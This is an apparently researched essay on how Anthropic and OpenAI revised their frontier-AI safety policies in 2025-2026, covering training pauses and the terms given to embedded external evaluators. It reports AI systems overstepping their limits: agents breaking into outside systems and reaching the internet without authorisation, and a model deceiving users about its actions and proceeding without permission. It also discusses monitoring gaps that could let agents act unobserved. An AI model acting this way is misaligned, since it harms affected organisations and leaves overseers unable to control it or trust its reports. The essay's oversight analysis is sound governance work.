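In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the policy's central promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nine months later the company said it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds, but the revised policy did not automatically require it to stop.

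### Who can change the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November. Changes to the policy are "proposed by the CEO and RSO" and then "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". The RSO, or Responsible Scaling Officer, is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The LTBT is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board of directors and which the company regularly briefs on its models and their risks.

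The board must consult the Trust about a change to the policy, but can go ahead even if the trustees object. The policy does not specify who appoints the trustees or who can dismiss them, so its text alone is not enough to judge how independent they are.

The Trust has more power over some individual decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Normally the CEO and the RSO approve the report, decide what the company may develop or deploy, and then inform the board and the Trust. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the danger, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, so the Trust can block the decision. The policy itself, however, would let the board remove this requirement by amending the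 text after only consulting the Trust.

Outside reviewers can criticise Anthropic's decisions but cannot block them. Anthropic must get a full external review when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also ask for a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, by which time the executives have usually made their decision.

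The policy requires no advance notice of an amendment. Anthropic has to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not have to invite comments or show that there are particular grounds for the change. If the board does nothing, the existing rule stays in force. The RSO also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so one employee can often decide whether to accept a more lenient reading of the text.

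### From the 2023 pledge to version 2.1

The original policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) repeats the commitment in those terms. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels, with more dangerous models requiring higher levels.

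Version 2.0, released in October 2024, followed a review of the policy's first year. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because it found that the shorter one led to rushed testing. Some of its tests had also not been designed to establish the required sixfold margin between its current models and dangerous ones. Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates, arguing that nobody could yet measure such a margin confidently.

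The same revision weakened the requirements for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. The first version required stricter safeguards for such a model, while the second required only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that, at the level it had first chosen, these abilities did not warrant the stricter safeguards.

These explanations are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed its shortfalls voluntarily. Still, it loosened the deadline and the safety margin after failing to meet them. An outside authority might well have approved both changes, but it would at least have asked whether Anthropic could meet the old rules with more effort.

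Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and added a threshold for models that could help a moderately well-resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities did not fall into neat levels, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

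A note in this version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The pledge to wait was therefore already conditional on what other companies did, and Anthropic would itself judge whether the condition had been met. The Soviet test pledge of 1959 had much the same weakness. People who read only the headline commitment could easily have thought it firmer than it was.

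### Narrower security, eight days before a release

The third safety level, ASL-3, included a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. At first, the only insiders it did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, widened this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections.

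The company called this a minor revision and gave two reasons. First, it said the main danger from weapons advice was that many people would get an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) was more likely to cause that than theft by one of a few employees. Second, it said the danger from models that automate research was mostly that they might sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

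Critics doubted both reasons. Criminals and rival states might steal a valuable model for other purposes, and it could then spread widely. Someone who stole a model able to do an entry-level researcher's work could use it to speed up their own AI development. Outside hackers also commonly break in through an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own staff may be less secure against criminals than it thinks.

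The new wording covered any employee with access to systems that process model weights. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether that meant a few engineers or a large share of the technical staff. The new wording also made the standard harder for employees to check, because they could no longer just ask themselves whether they could steal the weights.

The timing also raised the suspicion that, when Anthropic found that its model needed ASL-3, its security met the new standard but not the old one. If so, it could have been in breach until it changed the rule. There are innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. Even the critics thought the immediate danger was limited and considered most other developers' policies worse.

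### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day the company announced it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

The rewrite split the old commitments into two parts. The first covers what Anthropic expects to do whatever its competitors do. The second lists measures the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These measures are more demanding. For models that automate AI research, they include security strong enough to stop well-resourced state attackers and controls that even Anthropic's chief executive could not get around.

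Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both of which concern models past the threshold for automated AI research:

- **It is clearly ahead.** Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
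- **Its competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race and even one serious competitor has weak safeguards. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in cases its current policy does not cover. The company also decides which situation it is in, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

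Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express reports that the company also blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

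The new policy introduced the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that Anthropic grades publicly but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal, listed in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. In an update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October. The goal was specific enough to be useful, but Anthropic chose it, set the deadline and wrote the assessment. It could also have made the goal easier at any point, though it says it will try not to do so just because a target proves hard to meet.

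### Four revisions and a threshold

Anthropic amended the policy four more times in the next five months.

| Version and date (2026) | Main changes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, 29 April | Gave the Trust its powers over external reviews and a right to regular briefings | None given |
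| 3.3, 26 May | Changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refined when Anthropic must publish extra risk analyses | To follow the actual danger more closely |
| 3.4, 8 July | Changed the automated research threshold again; limited fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received them | The threshold was hard to define, and a growing company needed tighter secrecy |

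Version 3.2 gave outsiders more influence, so not all the changes favoured Anthropic. But the company's log shows no advance notice of the changes, since it dates every entry from version 2.0 to version 3.3 to the day the new version took effect.

The threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on a definition. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. "Dramatically" means that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years would. If an ordinary year multiplied a model's effective scale by 9, the faster year would have to multiply it by about 81, because the gains compound (9 × 9).

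Version 3.4 specified that the doubling is measured against the earlier pace of progress rather than the pace expected without AI tools. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the earlier speed. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, even though AI had doubled the pace compared with a world without it. The company wants to detect the start of a process in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress, and it argued that a steady pace is no sign of that.

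Within months, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, compares the versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The safety assessment of its newest model, dated 9 November, had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

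METR, which had access to the unredacted risk report of August 2026, calculated that the report's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the latest redefinition, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. There is no sign that Anthropic rewrote the definition to avoid the threshold, and four months later it declared the threshold met under the new wording. But because the figure was so close to two, a small change in wording could have decided the result, and only Anthropic could make one.

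Now that the threshold is met, the policy calls for ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of whether the models have dangerous goals. Anthropic promises to delay only in the two situations above. Version 2.1 required safeguards at a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, so under the old pledge Anthropic would probably have had to wait until those safeguards were in place. The comparison is inexact because the definition of the threshold has since changed, but the February revision seems to have removed a real constraint shortly before it would have applied.

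Any pause outside those two situations is up to Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems in four incidents during outside cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). A company could reasonably pause such evaluations until it understood what went wrong. But under version 3.4 the RSO approves the relevant decisions about development and deployment, and nobody outside the company has to agree before work resumes.

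### Should a safety policy be hard to change?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the if-then form in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, has given the most developed defence of the rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) identifies him as an advocate of the changes. Karnofsky led the work on the new version but defends it in his own name, not the company's. He thinks people should judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that a company has done wrong by changing its policy. He also thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but that this shouldn't make every change hard, whatever the policy or the reason.

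Binding promises work well only if the people who write them can predict what will be needed, and Karnofsky came to think that such predictions are harder than he had expected. A badly chosen requirement can take up the time of the staff who care most about safety, or encourage people to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He gives the example of security, where the old policy led Anthropic to put great effort into a few measures, such as limits on how fast data could leave its network. He worries that more ordinary security work suffered.

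The next level up was an even bigger problem. People at the company generally took it to require protection against hackers working for states within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get there in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The target was so far out of reach that it gave the staff little help in deciding what to do next.

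He also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anybody else. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk of weapons misuse was low. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer could spend years unable to show either, and if it stopped work during that time, governments and competitors might conclude that it was raising a false alarm.

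This argument is strong against fixed requirements that nobody can meet, but weaker as a case for letting the developer alone decide when to drop them. Karnofsky's best example of success also gives some support to commitments that are hard to meet. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to work together on blocking jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, even when the filters inconvenienced customers. Anthropic might not have achieved this with a goal it felt free to lower.

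Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people relied on Anthropic's earlier promises. He argues that Anthropic broke them, making future cooperation harder among AI companies and between companies and governments, though he credits it for openly admitting the change in advance. The charge is less clear-cut because Anthropic had warned, in the version 2.1 note and similar passages, that it might relax its limits if competitors did not keep to similar ones. Still, even Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

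*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, takes a middle view. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company would not keep. It finds the roadmaps and risk reports valuable, though both still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

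The dispute over the May 2025 change produced the clearest argument about timing. A developer learns more about a danger as it gets closer, so it may honestly conclude at the last minute that a lower standard is enough. But a company under pressure to release a product would say the same thing, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two cases apart. On this view, voluntary policies are useful for showing how a company currently weighs safety against its other aims, but nobody should treat them as commitments. Mowshowitz similarly reads version 3.0 as a plan that Anthropic can alter at any time and that therefore rests on trust.

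The critics replied that people can influence a policy only if they see a change before it takes effect. They wanted a general expectation that a company will not substantially weaken a rule just before applying it, and some suggested a period for public comment. Such a period need not prevent frequent changes, since the NIH often revised its guidelines under a 30-day notice rule. Anthropic's last four revisions came at intervals of about four to six weeks, so a month's notice would have slowed them only modestly.

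Notice of a change would expose a bad reason for it but would not stop the board from acting on that reason. Applying Karnofsky's standard requires someone to tell good reasons from bad ones, and the current procedure gives that task to directors whose company stands to gain from the change. A regulator could do it better, and so could a Trust with a veto if its trustees were independent.

Anthropic favours outside control for the whole industry. Its policy says that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it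 could not build AI safely. He also announced first steps towards following the proposals voluntarily, which he hopes to formalise over time, though Anthropic can withdraw them on its own until then.

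## OpenAI's 2026 training pauses and the evaluators placed inside the company

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has kept the power to relax its own limits. In the summer and autumn of 2026 it paused parts of its training several times, and each time it decided for itself when to resume. In November it agreed to let staff from four outside organisations examine some of its models and records. They can report what they find, but the announced terms give them no say over what OpenAI trains or releases.

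### Who can change the Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold for weapons or cyberattacks needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs.

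The company therefore writes the standard that must be met to end the halt. It had not written one when it published this version of the framework in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became that capable.

The Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior OpenAI staff, reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He also appoints the group's members and chair, and he can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them.

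Anthropic's board must approve a change before it takes effect. At OpenAI, a change stands unless the board intervenes, so a divided board would leave the chief executive's decision in place. The framework does not require an outsider's agreement or advance notice.

OpenAI loosened one limit by amendment in the second version, when it stopped tracking its models' ability to persuade. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that it had other policies on political manipulation. The same revision made automating AI research a separate category. A model is Critical in that category if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic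 acceleration is a doubling, so OpenAI seems to allow a much larger speed-up before its threshold is met, although the two companies measure progress differently.

There is also some doubt about who applies the framework day to day. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for it in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

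### When a rival takes the risk

The framework lets OpenAI change its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

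These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2025 note, which also allowed lower safeguards in response to a competitor. But they compare OpenAI's safeguards with those of the careless rival, so OpenAI could lower its own a long way if that rival had almost none. The remaining protection would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

Rivals can also affect the standard less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the danger that other companies' models already pose. The group could accept weaker safeguards on that ground in an ordinary review, without the public acknowledgement that the rival clause requires.

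### How OpenAI read its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Before the company deploys a model at that level internally on a large scale, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of evading this rule. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report on the model that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

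OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the misalignment safeguards were meant only for models that also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

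The critics' reading is the more natural one, though OpenAI's has some basis in the text. Where the framework describes the dangers of a High cyber model, it mentions that long-range autonomy could combine with hacking skill to defeat OpenAI's own controls. But the accompanying list of required safeguards does not make long-range autonomy a condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, had already treated cybersecurity as the one category that triggered safeguards of this kind, well before there was a model in dispute.

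Even if the wording had been ambiguous, OpenAI chose the reading that required less of it. That reading made the safeguards depend on an ability the company could not reliably measure, and OpenAI treated the missing evidence as a reason to go ahead, though a cautious reader could have decided to wait. OpenAI did not have to amend anything, and Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

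Other developers have made similar moves. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied in 71.9 percent of cases, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher also quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who said the company's old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

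### The pauses of August and September

The pauses followed a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents acted outside their limits. These included a July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and unauthorised internet access in September. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for doing well.

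The first four rows of the table below draw mainly on two OpenAI publications, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). The last row draws on news reports of a later OpenAI post.

| What stopped | Condition for restarting | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, from July | New security controls for each piece of work | Case by case |
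| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring | By 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements, with more evidence that models behaved as intended | 28 August |
| Parts of the development of Astra, and its release | Safeguards good enough for a model at the Critical level | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release by 1 September |
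| Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models, from late September | Additional safeguards, with no internet access during training | 1 October |

OpenAI judged in every case whether the condition was met. Its two posts on the August pauses mention no decision by an outsider or by its own board. The US government did not have to approve anything when OpenAI delayed Astra. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

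Someone other than OpenAI's executives may have had authority over the restarts. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's restructuring, points out that state attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI on safety and security decisions, including how quickly it resumes training. The group argues that the nonprofit overseeing OpenAI kept full control of these decisions and must answer for the outcome. The nonprofit's board could act as a check if it used that power, but it is still part of the organisation that wants to train the model.

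### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI's framework prescribes a halt for Critical models until the company has specified the right safeguards. However, OpenAI described a slowdown. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's research tasks were still on hold, while others continued under stricter controls.

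In OpenAI's defence, it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and by mid-August it had defined new security requirements for such work. But on 1 September it announced in a single post that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Nobody outside had a chance to question whether the new safeguards amounted to a Critical standard before OpenAI declared that they did. The company had said in August that it would revise the framework, but the September post applies the existing thresholds and mentions no new text.

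OpenAI published evidence for its decision. In tests of whether users could talk the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. These differences are large, but OpenAI designed the tests and produced the results itself, and a good result allowed it to release a product.

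OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which makes it harder to dismiss the pauses as just for show. Under the monitoring rules, staff are expected to pause the work if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is useful because uncertainty stops the work, whereas uncertainty had allowed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. However, employees still make the decision, and the company can rewrite the rule.

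OpenAI was in a hurry even while it was holding back. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar progress elsewhere.

### The restart of 1 October

The September pause was broader, covering both the training and the evaluation of the company's most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. NDTV dates the incident that prompted the pause to 2 September, but the Russian technology site The Geek gives 20 September, which fits better with a pause announced late that month. If the later date is right, the pause lasted 11 days at most.

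OpenAI said in a blog post on Friday 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models three weeks earlier, on 1 October. The news reports repeat that date, and none of them cites independent confirmation.

When OpenAI restarted training, it added a new restriction that frontier models would train without internet access, using stored copies of web pages for any browsing practice. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had used its own models to look for weaknesses and found some in almost every service that still connected training systems to the outside. The company said it had since patched its software and tightened network restrictions.

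The internet ban stays in place by default, and it was still OpenAI's policy in mid-November. OpenAI will lift it when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would look like. Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a decision to reconnect the models was justified, because there is no published test for it.

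OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. In Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems explains that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue without the user's permission. OpenAI said this model was separate from those affected by the training pause. Sam Altman described the cancellation as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. A company needs little outside pressure to hold back a model when safety and product quality both favor doing so. The training pauses are better evidence of restraint, because they set OpenAI back with no certainty that its competitors would pause too.

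InfoCom reports that OpenAI, in its 30 November proposal for shared limits, complained of having to make choices like the autumn pause without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Two of the leading companies slowed down in the same year, each setting its own terms, and neither could reliably know how long the other would wait.

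### A safety case before each training run

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI called full safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" because AI systems can develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability.

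The guidelines cover training models to behave, containing them, and monitoring them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean up training data and exercises so that models do not earn rewards for cheating. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and connect the monitoring to an alarm that automatically pauses a run. Developers should check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set the level of recognition that would block further work. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the internal or public use of a finished model.

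Under the framework, a training run continues unless somebody finds that the model has crossed a threshold. A compulsory safety case would reverse that default by stopping the run until somebody had made the argument for continuing, so missing evidence would count against the developer. It would also make OpenAI's reading of the rules for GPT-5.3-Codex harder to defend.

By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its process. Much depends on who can reject a safety case's argument, and under the framework the chief executive would still make the final decision. A safety case that the same company writes and accepts can still be useful, since it forces staff to write down their assumptions. It would be much more useful to outsiders if they could see it and test its claims.

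### The promise of employee-level access

Embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a developer with access to its models, data or staff, are meant to do some of that testing. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed his company to admitting such evaluators and giving them the same level of access as employees. He also called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development and for governments to cooperate globally, but Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

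OpenAI had already run a similar trial from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's computers, which never left the building.

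The two researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents act unobserved. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected more openness in future.

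The trial overlapped with OpenAI's pauses and restarts. Outside evaluators were therefore inside the company, examining the monitoring system as it had stood on 21 July, while OpenAI improved that system and decided when to resume. In its account of the August restarts, OpenAI does not describe them as conditional on the evaluators' findings, and the summary appeared almost two months after the largest run had restarted.

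A separate inquiry into the Hugging Face incident showed how much time such work takes. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site at first, and six in total. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident, or missing important details.

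### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether that was justified.

The researchers' own statements are mostly about the evaluators' terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in what they could see. Altman had already promised access like an employee's, so Balesni asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all. He said nobody had a good answer. All three researchers thought the terms announced in November were a retreat from Altman's promise and made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to.

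A company has a legitimate interest in controlling confidential information, and an employee who ignores its rules may deserve to be fired even if his motives are good. Too little is public about these three cases for an outsider to judge them. Whoever was right, any OpenAI employee had reason after October to think carefully before volunteering information, and evaluators learn a lot from employees who do.

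### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. California had just sued the company over its safety record. OpenAI said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

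The table below combines the terms given by Mowshowitz, Mother Jones and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A dash marks a term these accounts do not give. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would reveal it | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | What goes on inside models during training |
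| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests, safety case documents and researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | – | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | – |
| Funding | OpenAI provides tools and computing power; fees – | Resources by agreement with OpenAI; fees – | OpenAI provides tools and computing power; fees – | – |
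| Publication | Two reports | – | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | – | – | – |
| Power to stop or approve work | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and some of them protect it well. Apollo can explain in its reports how a redaction affects its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. The METR and Redwood trial had no such protection in the summer. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement. OpenAI can also withhold information on the grounds that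 sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk, or expose its intellectual property.

OpenAI chose the run that METR would examine, though METR can set its own priorities within it. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two organizations agreeing on its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed in October.

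Goodfire looks more like a supplier than an auditor, since its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. The refusal suggests some independence, though it is awkward for a firm to criticise a client that might want to buy it.

Under Anthropic's published policy, outside reviewers work from the company's own risk reports. The assessors at OpenAI can instead run their own experiments on unreleased models, which can reveal problems the developer missed. A reviewer who depends on a report can usually find only the problems that are evident from what the developer chose to include.

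### First phase or broken promise

Critics compared the November terms with what Altman had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

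If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. The WEU inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they needed a firm's consent to enter its factory. Apollo's position is worse in one respect, because an employee with something to report would have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. An assessor with that task could have examined how OpenAI interpreted the framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, or whether Astra's safeguards met a Critical standard. He still welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and he considers the four organisations good choices.

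Mother Jones is more critical, arguing that an investigation is not independent if its subject has the final say over much of what the investigators see. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its strongest point comes from METR's own October proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

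OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, an OpenAI employee, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, according to an earlier Reuters report that CNA mentions.

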